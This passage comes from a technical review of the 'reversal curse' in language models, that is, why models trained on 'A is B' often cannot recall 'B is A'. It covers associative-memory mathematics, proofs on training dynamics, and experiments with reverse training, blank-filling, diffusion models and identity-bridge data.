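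The poem scores are much closer to the fine-tuning results than to the scores on Wikipedia facts, probably because of the training text. Writers state a fact about a band in many ways, but hardly anyone prints a poem with its lines in reverse. A poem is also an ordered list, and people too recall ordered lists better forward than backward. So the poem results are weak evidence that a model's memory for *facts* differs from a person's, even though they show the largest gap between forward and backward recall reported for a deployed model.

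A model can nonetheless recall an earlier line if the text provides an indirect route. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one when it was allowed to think. It wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one, and recalled the verse with the new number. This works because Bible texts on the internet have verse numbers both before and after the verses, so the model can recall either one from the other.

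*Library-Like Behavior In Language Models is Enhanced by Self-Referencing Causal Cycles* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general version. Its starting example is the US national anthem, where models often cannot say which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". But a repeated phrase can join a later part of a text to an earlier one. Suppose a web page prints a song's title, then its words, and then the title again. From a line near the end, a model can continue forward to the title, then to the opening line, and on to the line just before the one it started from. The model can thus answer a backward question even though every step follows the order of the training text.

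Nwadike and colleagues call the repeated phrases cycle tokens, and argue that because of them the reversal curse is not always an obstacle in practice. The loop resembles how people appear to recall a short list in reverse, by repeatedly running through it forward. Both methods need a familiar starting point that leads to the right place. A model has no such loop to follow when the name of an obscure parent is mentioned only once, on one page.

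### Reversing digits in the prompt

Psychologists often test backward recall with the digit span task, in which a person hears or sees a string of digits and repeats it in order or in reverse. Adults average about seven digits forward and five backward. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave the same task to six openly available models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It used random strings of 7, 15, 20, 30 and 50 digits and varied the wording and layout of the instructions.

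All six models repeated even the longest strings almost perfectly in order. Most had a backward span of 11 to 20 digits, and the larger model in each family did better than the smaller one. People lose about 30 per cent of their span when they reverse a string, and most of the models lose well over half. The models' true loss could be greater, because no string was long enough to find the limit of their forward span.

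In this task, a person has to hold the digits in memory after they are gone, while a model can still read them in its prompt. The model doesn't need to recall anything from its weights, so a one-way link between stored facts cannot be the cause of its errors. The difficulty is writing out a visible string in an unfamiliar order, so this result is not another sign that models are more one-sided than people. De Langis and colleagues also deliberately did not let the models reason before answering, because people have to respond quickly.

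The probability of the correct output also affects how well a model reverses text in its prompt. *Embers of Autoregression (2023)* reports a test in which GPT-4 had to restore sentences whose words were in reverse order. Its accuracy was 97 per cent when the restored sentence was likely and 53 per cent when it was unlikely. Random digits have no likely order to help the model, so digit span and the reversal of ordinary sentences are not interchangeable measures. Neither can replace a test of facts learned in training.

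## Mathematical models of one-way and two-way association

Psychologists have described associative memory with equations since about 1970, and researchers who study language models now use nearly the same ones. The equations define terms such as "link" and "one-way" exactly, and they show why next-token training tends to store a fact in one direction.

In these models, each item is a vector, a list of numbers that describe its features. The memory is a matrix, a grid of numbers. To recall an item, the model multiplies the matrix by the vector of the cue.

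### A one-way memory

Suppose the two items in a pair are *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0, 1). A simple way to store them is the outer product *W* = *ba*′, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number of *b* times the *j*th number of *a*. Only one entry is not zero:

| *W* = *ba*′ | Cue *a* | Cue *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Returns *a*** | 0 | 0 |
| **Returns *b*** | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying *W* by *a* gives the first column of *W*, (0, 1), which is *b*. Multiplying *W* by *b* gives the second column, (0, 0), so the backward cue retrieves nothing.

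Kahana calls this a heteroassociative memory, because one pattern brings back a different one. It can store a whole list if the matrices for all the pairs are added together. Each cue then returns its partner perfectly if the vectors have length one and do not overlap. If they overlap, the cue also returns traces of other items.

Although *b* retrieves nothing, the matrix still contains the information that *a* and *b* belong together. Someone who could inspect *W* could recover *a* by multiplying *W* by *b* from the other side. The memory itself can only multiply in the usual way, but that is enough for a multiple-choice test where *a* is among the options, because each option can be looked up in the forward direction to see which one retrieves *b*.

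### Two-way memories

An autoassociative memory adds the two vectors and associates the sum with itself: *W* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*)′. In the example, *a* + *b* is (1, 1), so all four entries of the matrix are 1. Either cue now returns (1, 1), which is the whole pair. Multiplying out the brackets shows why:

*W* = *aa*′ + *ab*′ + *ba*′ + *bb*′

The term *ba*′ is the forward link from the one-way memory, *ab*′ is the backward link, and the other two connect each item to itself. The forward and backward links must be equally strong, which is the associative symmetry hypothesis in mathematical form. If one item makes a stronger impression than the other, so that the memory stores 2*a* + *b*, both links double.

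Kahana also wrote down a memory with a separate weight for each direction:

*W* = γ*f* *ba*′ + γ*b* *ab*′

Here γ*f* and γ*b* are the strengths of the forward and backward links. Setting γ*b* to zero gives the one-way memory. If both weights vary from pair to pair, the independent-associations hypothesis corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0 between them, and associative symmetry to ρ = 1 with equal average weights.

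When the vectors are long and study strengthens some pairs much more than others, the correlation between what the two cues retrieve is close to ρ, which is why Kahana tested every pair twice. For a list of 12 pairs, with vectors of 300 numbers and independent weights that average 1, Kahana's formula gives a correlation of about .05 if the weights have a standard deviation of .5, but about .58 if it is .1. Recall in both directions depends on the same two item vectors, so when the weights hardly vary, differences between items account for most of the agreement. Kahana's students saw some pairs five times and others once, so the strength of the links probably varied enough for the test to be informative.

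Convolution, another way to store a pair, combines two vectors of *n* numbers into one of 2*n* − 1 numbers, in the same way that one multiplies polynomials. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) the result is (0, 1, 0), whichever comes first. A matching operation called correlation then recovers *b* from *a* and *a* from *b*. Since the stored vector is the same for both orders, it cannot record which item was on the left. *Order within associations as a test of association-memory models* (Caplan and Rehani, 2010) tested the models on people using this property. Convolution predicts that people who remember a pair can only guess its order, while matrix models, as psychologists have usually applied them, predict perfect memory for the order. People fell between the two, so neither kind of model quite matches how people remember pairs.

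### How a two-way memory can look one-way

Wolford pointed out that two separate links, one in each direction, can look symmetric on average. A perfectly symmetric memory can also produce unequal forward and backward recall. Kahana calls both cases model mimicry.

The lopsidedness comes from interference. Suppose that A already has five associates, *x*₁ to *x*₅, and B has two, *y*₁ and *y*₂. A person then learns the pair A–B, and an autoassociative memory stores every association equally strongly. The cues return:

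- from *a*: 6*a* + *b* + *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅
- from *b*: 3*b* + *a* + *y*₁ + *y*₂

Leaving out the cue itself, *b* is one of six equally strong candidates when A is the cue, and *a* is one of three when B is the cue. A random choice among them would be right one time in six given A and one time in three given B, so A is the worse cue even though the link between A and B is the same in both directions. Kahana's computer simulations gave the same pattern, with so much interference that he suggested people must also use the context of the experiment to narrow their search.

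Interference does not easily explain the Cruise case, however. Tom Cruise has many associates, including films, co-stars and former wives, while Mary Lee Pfeiffer has few apart from her son. If memory were symmetric, recalling Pfeiffer from Cruise should therefore be harder than recalling Cruise from Pfeiffer, but GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern.

The prediction is less clear in practice, because the question about Cruise contains the word "mother", which rules out most of his associates. GPT-4 also processes a name as a series of tokens, and "Mary", "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" each have many associates, such as the actress Michelle Pfeiffer for "Pfeiffer". At the level of tokens, the obscure name might therefore be the cue with more interference.

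Berglund and colleagues' probability test is better evidence on this question than the models' answers. Interference adds rivals but does not remove the right answer. In the example, *b* still returns *a* with a strength of 1, and an unrelated item with a strength of 0. Language models convert such strengths, called logits, into probabilities by a formula in which the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so rivals don't affect it. A symmetric memory should therefore give the right name a higher probability than a random name, even with interference. Berglund and colleagues found no sign of such an advantage after fine-tuning, which fits *W* = *ba*′ much better than a two-way memory with interference.

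### What next-token training stores

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, contains many matrices, and it is not obvious that any of them should resemble *ba*′. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, show how the resemblance arises. A transformer has one vector for a token that it reads, the input embedding, and another for a token that it predicts, the output embedding. Suppose these vectors are fixed and training adjusts only a matrix *W* between them. Then each update adds or subtracts outer products of the form

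(output embedding of the next token) × (input embedding of the current token)′

This is the product *ba*′, where *a* is the current token and *b* is the next token. The trained matrix is a weighted sum of such products, plus what remains of its random starting values. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) applies the same idea to factual recall, treating the weights in two main parts of the transformer as associative memories.

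The separate vectors for reading and predicting resemble the two versions of a picture in Urcuioli's account of pigeons. In a transformer with separate embeddings, "Cruise" as a cue and "Cruise" as an answer are different vectors until training connects them.

The direction of the link follows from the gradient, which is the list of changes that training makes to the weights to reduce the model's error. For the sequence "A B", the error is −log *P*(B | A). Let *W*(A, *k*) be the logit the model gives to token *k* after reading A. In the simplest case, where each of these logits is a separate weight, the gradient is:

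- for the weights used after reading A: *P*(*k* | A) − 1 if *k* is B, and *P*(*k* | A) for every other token
- for the weights used after reading B: 0

Training moves each weight against its gradient, so the logit of B after A rises and every other logit after A falls. The model's predictions after B do not change.

For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of four names and starts with all its weights at zero. It makes one update on "Cruise Pfeiffer", with a step size of 1.

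| Name read | Cruise next | Pfeiffer next | Hanks next | Ford next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | .175 | .475 | .175 | .175 |
| Pfeiffer | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 |

Repeating the update brings the probability of "Pfeiffer" after "Cruise" close to 1 but doesn't change the second row. In real text, other words follow "Pfeiffer", so training raises their probabilities in the second row and slightly lowers that of "Cruise". By contrast, a model that learns by filling in blanks has to predict A from B whenever A is the blank, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* proves for a one-layer model that this strengthens the link from B to A.

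### Proofs for small models

The example with four names gives every prediction its own weight. A real model shares its weights among many predictions, so an update on "A is B" could in principle also affect "B is A". *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines how large this effect is.

In a bilinear model, the logit of *y* after *x* is *x*′Θ*y*, where *x* and *y* are fixed random vectors and Θ is a matrix of trainable weights. An update on the pair (*x*, *y*) adds roughly *xy*′ to Θ. This raises the forward logit by about 1 and the backward logit, that of *x* after *y*, by about the square of the dot product of *x* and *y*. For random vectors of 1,000 numbers, this square is typically around 0.001, so learning the forward direction barely changes the backward logit.

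The training data included many other pairs in both orders, which might have taught the model that pairs are reversible. One pair appeared in one order only. Zhu and colleagues proved that the error on its reverse stays high throughout training:

reverse error now / reverse error at the start ≥ (training error now / training error at the start)^ε

The number ε can be arbitrarily close to zero if the vectors are long enough. With ε = .01, for instance, training that cuts the forward error to a thousandth of its original value leaves at least 93 per cent of the reverse error. A symmetric Θ would give the correct answer to every question, but the training does not reward symmetry itself.

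Zhu and colleagues say the result also applies to a pretrained model that initially grasps the concept of reversal. This goes somewhat beyond their actual assumption, which is only that the model starts with roughly chance-level probabilities for the new facts in both directions. A real pretrained model might have much more useful knowledge about how relations work.

Their other theorem concerns a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences of the form "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for every sentence in the training data. If only the reverse of a sentence was in the data, the probability of the right answer for that sentence never rises above 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With 800 tokens, that limit is 0.125%.

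Zhu and colleagues define attention (the mechanism that decides which earlier tokens affect a prediction) in a way that makes the model's output depend on the first token and not on the arrow. The model would therefore give the same answer to "Who is Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Cruise's father?" It could never learn a rule about inverse relations, only a lookup table that happened to be symmetric. The theorem explains well why a plain lookup table is one-way, but it is weak evidence about a model that can represent the relation.

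The researchers therefore trained deeper models, based on the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, in which the arrow can affect the answer. They trained their main model, which had 24 layers, on 140 pairs in both orders and another 60 in one order, with 3,000 passes through the data. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on the 60 missing reversals. Its logits were large for the trained directions and near zero for the others. The failure persisted with 12 or 48 layers, with larger and smaller vocabularies, and with names of two or three tokens. It disappeared when the forward statement was in the prompt.

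Response availability complicates these tests too. Each token belonged to only one pair, so a model trained on "A → B" but not its reverse never had to produce A. It could learn to avoid A as an answer altogether, which would hide a weak backward link. This may be why the probability of the right answer sometimes fell below its starting level.

### Several steps through a one-way memory

Zhu and colleagues also proved that a one-layer model that learns "A → B" and "B → C" separately does not learn to go directly from A to C. The matrix *W* = *ba*′ + *cb*′ shows why, since the cue *a* returns only *b*. If the model writes *b* down and uses it as the next cue, it gets *c*, a simple example of how thinking through intermediate steps can retrieve a fact that a direct question does not.

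With this memory, the model cannot get from *b* back to *a*, however many steps it takes. Adding one more forward link, from *c* to *a*, lets it answer a backward question by going from *b* to *c* and then to *a*. The repeated song title in Nwadike and colleagues' work provides this kind of loop.

### Filling in the reverse block

If training doesn't reward a symmetric matrix, researchers might change the training data so that it does. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* does this by adding an "identity bridge" to the data instead of reversed facts. The bridge consists of statements that are true of everyone, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

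One mathematical analysis covers a one-layer transformer that learns *N* pairs, such as wives and husbands. The model's matrix has the same layout as the small table above, but each cell is a block of *N* by *N* numbers. The lower left block maps each wife to her husband, and the upper right block maps each husband to his wife. After training on only the wife-to-husband facts, the upper right block is provably zero, so the model can only guess among the wives when given a husband.

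The reason differs a little from Zhu and colleagues' explanation. Here the matrix is the product of two smaller sets of weights, as it is in a real transformer. Gradient descent on such a product tends towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that still gets every training example right by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm is a measure of a matrix's size, and minimising it favours matrices built from few separate patterns. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it equals √(a² + b² + c² + d² + 2|ad − bc|).

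A single pair is enough to show the main idea, if one leaves out the relation. Let *g* be the backward link.

| | Forward fact only | With the identity bridge |
|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | 0, *g* | 1, *g* |
| **Bottom row** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Nuclear norm if *g* = 0** | 1 | 2.24 |
| **Nuclear norm if *g* = 0.5** | 1.5 | 2.06 |
| **Nuclear norm if *g* = 1** | 2 | 2 |

With the forward fact alone, the norm is smallest when there is no backward link. Adding the identity statements forces the two diagonal entries to be positive, and the norm is then smallest when *g* is 1. In terms of the two-way memory, *aa*′, *bb*′ and *ba*′ come from the data, and *ab*′ comes from the preference for a simple matrix. Their sum is (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*)′.

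This depends on the matrix being a product. If training instead minimized the sum of the matrix's squared entries, *g* would stay at zero even with the identity bridge. The full theorem covers two or more pairs and includes the relation. Under it, the right reversed answer gets a higher logit than every other name. The theorem also assumes that the model pays equal attention to the name and the relation, and that the vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of the vector for "husband". The second assumption builds in the knowledge that the relations are opposites, which an untrained model would not have.

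### The identity bridge in a real model

The researchers then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples. Trained on the plain statements that work in the theorem, the model never learned to reverse the facts, and it often completed "The wife of Bob is" with "Bob".

The researchers had more success with a reworded version. They trained the model on three statements about each couple, for example that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. The first statement appeared six times as often as the others. The model then named Bob's wife correctly about half the time, compared with almost never after training on the forward facts alone. Results were similar for parents and children.

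Guessing among 100 names would be right about 1% of the time, so the model had clearly learned something about who was married to whom. Practice at producing "Alice" doesn't explain the gain, because the plain version provided that practice too. But "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is close to a reversed fact. A model that can replace "Alice's husband" with "Bob" gets the answer to the test question, "The wife of Bob is Alice". That sentence never appears in the data, but for every couple the data include a sentence that applies the relation "wife" to a description of the husband.

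The remedy also depended heavily on the length of the names and on weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights during training. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers, about 50 per cent for ordinary two-token names, and 10 per cent for three-token names. It was 12 per cent at a weight decay of 0.15, 55 per cent at 0.30 and 33 per cent at 0.45. This is good evidence that next-token training can produce backward links, but it is not yet a practical way to get them, because names like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" are at least as long as the ones that gave the worst result.

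### What the simple models leave out

Linear memories have trouble with relations. As Bietti and colleagues point out, a linear matrix treats a combination of inputs as a sum, so it returns whatever goes with the first input plus whatever goes with the second. This sum is enough to find Cruise's mother if she is the only mother connected with him. But if Beth has a mother, Ann, and a daughter, Cara, who is also a mother, then the cue "Beth" supports both Ann and Cara, and so does the cue "mother". The memory's output therefore doesn't distinguish Beth's mother from her daughter. Deep networks are not linear, so their response to "Beth's mother" can differ from the sum of their responses to "Beth" and "mother".

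In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. For half the families, the training data included all 36 facts about who was whose husband, wife, parent, child or sibling. For the other half, the researchers left out every fact about mothers and fathers and used these facts to test the models. All 27 models learned the training data perfectly, but those trained with little weight decay failed the test. With more weight decay, some models answered almost every question correctly while others still failed, and in some cases a successful model and a failed one differed only in their random seed.

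The successful models seem to have organised the facts in a way that the simple memories cannot. Kim and colleagues found that they could describe each relation in the successful models' middle layers by its own matrix, *M*, with *s*′*Mo* close to 1 when the relation holds between *s* and *o*. The same matrix also describes the inverse relation once its rows and columns are swapped, because *s*′*Mo* equals *o*′*M*′*s*. Swapping them in the matrix for "husband" gave a matrix that identified wives. The models that failed the test showed no such structure.

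This is probably the best evidence that next-token training can lead to something like a two-way relation, but the test was easier than most. Everyone in a family shared a middle and last name, so the name in a question about someone's father narrowed the answer to a few people. The models could also combine several facts. If Ann's husband is Bill and Bill's son is Carl, then Carl's father is Bill. And unlike Zhu and colleagues' models, they had been trained to give the parents' names in answer to other questions. Weight decay is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zhu and colleagues also used a lot of it and their models still could not reverse isolated pairs.

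The simple models also assume that the vectors for different items are arbitrary. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports that transformers often learn vectors that reflect how the items are connected. The researchers had models memorise a large network of points, one connection at a time. Points a few steps apart in the network ended up with vectors that were close together, even if those points had never appeared together in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory. In its simplest form, the strength of the link between *u* and *v* is the dot product of their vectors, with no matrix in between.

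A memory of that form would have no reversal failures, because the product of *u* and *v* is the same in either order. But when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on large networks, they found it important to supply every connection in both directions to avoid the reversal curse. This may not have been necessary for smaller networks. So a transformer can learn a lot about how things are related overall and still need to see each link in both directions.

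## Attempts to make models learn facts in both directions

If models fail to reverse facts because next-token training never makes them predict A from B, then training that includes this prediction should fix the problem. Some researchers have added it in various ways. Others have instead changed how a model represents names, or what it can read when it answers. Because each remedy changes something different, comparing their results can help show what causes the failure.

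### Training on reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every document twice, once as written and once in reverse. The model still predicts from left to right, but in the reversed copy the end of each sentence comes first. Software finds the names and keeps their words in the normal order. For example, "Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise".

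Reverse training worked better when it kept names intact, especially longer ones. In a test with made-up names, researchers trained models on every fact forward and half of the facts backward, then tested whether they could reverse the rest. Models given ordinary training scored zero. Those given reverse training with intact names scored 100 per cent, whether the names had two, three or five words. When the researchers also reversed the words inside names, accuracy was 95.8 per cent for two-word names, 16.9 per cent for three-word names and 2.0 per cent for five-word names, apparently because a model trained on "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" has trouble producing "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

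The invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments gave a similar result. When the question supplied all six facts about a person, a model gave the full name 0 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 99.0 per cent after reverse training that kept names intact. But no version of the method enabled a model to name a person from a birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues suggest that, because the name comes after all the other facts in a reversed biography, the model links it to the facts as a group rather than to each one separately.

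They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities. For name-first facts, backward accuracy rose from 0 to 89.7 per cent. For description-first facts, where the backward question asks for the description, it rose only from 4 to 6 per cent, probably because this method keeps names in order but scrambles descriptions. Another version cuts the text into random segments of up to 25 tokens and reverses their order. This version keeps longer stretches intact and raised the two scores to 99 and 70 per cent.

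Models trained on the reversed text, which is barely English, could still answer ordinary English questions. So the link they learned between two items depends on which came first, but not much on the grammar of the training sentence.

The benefit was much smaller for facts about real people. The researchers trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text and others on half of that text in both directions. Given ten tries to name a celebrity from a parent's name, the ordinary model succeeded 3.9 per cent of the time and the best reverse-trained model 10.4 per cent. To save computation, the researchers kept names intact in only 5 per cent of that model's reversed text, which may partly explain the small gain. The model also did slightly worse than the ordinary one on standard benchmarks, averaging 47.6 per cent against 49.4. The smaller amount of distinct text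 probably explains this difference, since a model trained on the same half once, in the normal order, averaged 47.5 per cent.

### Filling in blanks

Researchers can also keep the text in its normal order, hide some of the words and train the model to fill them in. If they hide "Daphne Barrington", the model has to work out the name from the description that follows.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this with GLM, a family of models that can learn either by next-token training or by filling in blanks. They also adapted Llama models, which normally use only earlier words, to use later words as well during fine-tuning, but not at test time. All the models learned the name-first celebrity facts.

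| Model | Training | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Next token | 69.3% | 0% |
| | Blanks | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion | Next token | 72.0% | 0% |
| | Blanks | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion | Next token | 67.3% | 0% |
| | Blanks | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama, 13 billion | Next token | 58.7% | 0% |
| | Blanks | 66.0% | 71.7% |

The GLM results are hard to explain by anything except the training objective, since the facts, the questions and the starting model were the same.

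Blank-filling made the right description more probable for description-first facts, but the models still rarely produced it. Lv and colleagues suspect this is because many descriptions can fit one name. Scoring only the models' answers, and not their probabilities, would have missed this weak backward link.

### Why diffusion models do better

Masked diffusion models learn entirely by filling in blanks where a random share of the words in each text has been hidden. Once trained, they write by starting from blanks and filling them in over several steps.

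It is not obvious why learning to fill the blank in "___ is B" should help with a question of the form "B is ___", where B comes before the blank. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* offers an explanation for a one-layer model, in which the support that B gives to A at a blank is a product:

support for A = α × *Y*(A, B)

Here *Y*(A, B) is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and α is the share of the model's attention given to B. In most modern designs, the position of B affects α but not *Y*. Training on one word order therefore strengthens a link that also applies in the other order. Suppose training raises *Y* to 4, and B gets 60 per cent of the attention in the trained order and 30 per cent in the other. The support for A is then 2.4 in the trained order and 1.2 in the other.

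The researchers tested this by training one-layer models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. In sequences of ten tokens, a diffusion model got 43.1 per cent of the reversed pairs right and a next-token model got none, although both scored above 99 per cent in the trained order. The diffusion model's accuracy on reversed pairs fell to 11.5 per cent when the researchers encoded position in a way that does affect the stored link, and rose to 99.8 per cent when they used an encoding in which reversing the order only adds a fixed amount to the attention score. These results are good evidence for the explanation, at least in small models.

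Larger diffusion models have a similar advantage. The same researchers fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA and Dream, on statements that named a parent and then the child. LLaDA answered 48.3 per cent of the reversed questions correctly and Dream 50.0 per cent, while three next-token models scored between 0.5 and 15.9 per cent. The theory explains how a model can reuse a link once it has learned that "child" is the inverse of "parent", but not how it learns this.

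Diffusion models still fail about half the time, partly for reasons other than direction. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then trained it to answer "A's parent is whom?" and tested it with four questions.

| Question | Person given | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | A | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | A | 24.5% |
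| Who is B's child? | B | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | B | 24.9% |

The model did much worse on "Whose child is A?" than on "Who is B's child?", even though the first question starts from the same person as the practised question and has the same answer. Much of the apparent reversal failure here must therefore come from the unfamiliar wording. He and colleagues also tried hiding whole names at once, so that the model could not predict "York" from "New". With the same practice, their method raised the score on "Who is B's child?" only to 49.8 per cent.

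### One fact or two entries

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* examines whether a model that answers in both directions has stored one fact or two entries, one for each direction. It uses two kinds of blank-filling. The first is BERT's training method, in which the model uses the words on both sides of the blank. The second keeps next-token training but puts a copy of the sentence with a blank before the complete sentence, as in "___ are more dangerous than glon; femp are more dangerous than glon", so the model has to produce "femp" after reading "glon".

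The table shows the models' backward accuracy on facts they had read in only one order. Models trained with next-token prediction alone had scored close to zero on this test.

| Facts | BERT's method | Copy with blanks | Either method, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between 1,000 made-up items | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

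In the last column, training hid other words but never A, the item that a backward question asks for. Backward recall did not improve, even though the models could use A and B together in every example. Another version hid A and the relation but never B. That model failed even at forward recall. Given A, it produced B 0 per cent of the time, although it had read the exact sentence containing both throughout training. These models evidently have to predict one item from the other to link them, and reading the two together is not enough.

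When A is never hidden, the model also loses practice at producing A, so response availability could account for some of the drop. However, *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* showed with plain identity statements that practice alone doesn't produce a backward link.

The successful models had learned more than an association between two items. When given "glon are more dangerous than", which swaps the names but keeps the relation, they never answered "femp".

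To examine how the models stored the facts, the researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it answered a forward question and just before it answered the matching backward one. If both answers came from a single stored fact, the two activity patterns should be more alike than the patterns for unrelated facts. With both kinds of blank-filling, the forward and backward patterns stayed far apart.

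Even if the patterns for a fact and its reversal are far apart, they might differ in a regular way, for example if reversing a fact always shifts the pattern in the same direction. To test this, the researchers subtracted the pattern for each reversed fact from the pattern for the original, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. For models trained on copies with blanks, the classifier did no better than chance when the separate facts were unrelated or shared only a relation. For models trained by BERT's method, it mostly failed when the separate facts were about the same item A. The researchers conclude that models trained by either method probably store the two directions as distinct entries.

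The evidence for this reasonable reading is weaker than it looks. The classifier can detect only linear patterns, as the researchers acknowledge, so it could have missed a more complicated rule for reversing facts. The distances compare a model about to produce B with one about to produce A, so the patterns should differ somewhat however the model stores the fact. For example, if *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = (0, 1), the symmetric memory matrix *ab*′ + *ba*′ returns *b* for the cue *a* and *a* for the cue *b*, and those outputs don't overlap at all.

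A better test is to change what a model has stored in one direction and check whether the other direction changes too. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) did this in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* using knowledge editing, which replaces a fact by adjusting a small part of a model's weights. After a forward edit, LLaDA gave the new answer to the forward prompt about 96 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on backward questions barely changed, from 22.4 to 22.5 per cent. Dream's backward score did not improve after a forward edit either. A separate backward edit raised LLaDA's backward accuracy to 42.0 per cent, and fitting the edits to many versions of the sentence with different words hidden raised it to 63.2 per cent.

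If LLaDA stored each fact once, a forward edit should have changed the backward answers. This test is the most direct evidence that the model stores the two directions separately, but it is not conclusive, because editing one part of the network is a cruder change than learning from text. It also shows that being able to read in both directions isn't enough for backward recall. Diffusion training helps with backward questions because it sometimes hides A and the model has to produce it, whereas the forward edit only taught the model to produce B.

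The forward edit did help when the model had to judge a reversed statement instead of producing an answer, raising LLaDA's score from 30.6 to 38.9 per cent. If the statement contains both names, the model can check it using the forward link, as in a multiple-choice test.

Guo and colleagues also traced how LLaDA looks up a fact. Its first layer mixes the wording of the relation into the representation of whichever name is visible, and the next few layers use this mixture to find the answer. The lookup therefore starts from a different representation for each direction and each wording. This may be why rewording the question hurt LLaDA's performance so much in He and colleagues' tests.

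### One name in two roles

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) argue that training on reversed text or blank-filling avoids the real problem, because the model still doesn't store the two directions as one fact. They wanted a model to learn a general rule for reversing facts from some examples and apply it to facts it had read in only one direction.

The researchers began with a simplified task in which each person and each relation had a single vector, and the model answered by comparing its prediction with all of these vectors. The training data included facts in both directions for up to 100,000 people, so that the model could learn the rule. For other people, it included each fact in only one direction. Standard transformers learned to reverse these one-direction facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer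 always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

The result is surprising because Zhu and colleagues' models and the model trained on 19,800 reversible examples had failed at a similar task. Wang and Sun trained for 3 million steps and reported the best result reached during training. Their model also compared its predictions with the concepts' vectors. Either difference may have affected the result.

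The success disappeared when Wang and Sun gave people ordinary names, with a first and a last name. Each first or last name was one token long and shared by ten people. Standard transformers reversed 0.0 per cent of the facts, however many layers they had. Wang and Sun suggest two causes, which they call inconsistency and entanglement.

Inconsistency means that a model represents the same person differently in different roles. It represents Mary Stone in its lower layers when her name is in the input and in its upper layers when it is about to output her name, and nothing in next-token training makes the two representations match. What the model learns about her as an answer may therefore not be available when she is the subject of a question. Urcuioli explained pigeons' failures in much the same way.

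Entanglement means that learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about someone with a similar name. Suppose that two names produce the activity patterns α and β inside the network, and that *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients for the two people's representations. If both names occur in the same training step, the first person's representation changes by

−η(‖α‖² *g*₁ + (α·β) *g*₂)

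where η is the step size. With α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1, so the other person's gradient counts half as much as the first person's own. If the patterns did not overlap, it would not count at all.

Wang and Sun then built a model to remove each cause. To make the representations consistent, they had the model predict a representation of the next person instead of the tokens of that person's name, a design known as a joint-embedding predictive architecture. Training compares this prediction with the representation the model forms when it reads the name, so the person's representations in the two roles have to match. This was enough for the model to reverse many of the facts it had read in one direction, without reversed copies of those facts or any training to fill in blanks.

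The model's performance fell as the researchers added layers and as more people shared each name, as expected if entanglement was the cause. Widening the network helped only slightly. A memory layer that keeps the patterns for different names apart helped far more, even though the two versions had nearly the same number of parameters. A standard next-token model with the same memory layer still failed, so keeping names apart helps only once the representations are consistent.

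This is the best evidence that reversal failures come partly from how models represent people and things, not only from what they have to predict. But the design relies heavily on knowledge the researchers supplied. They told the model where each name was, and they designed the memory layer on the assumption that each name belongs to exactly one person and each person has only one name. The model also only had to select the right representation, not write out the name. It learned the rule from thousands of facts that did appear in both directions.

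### Bringing the original text back

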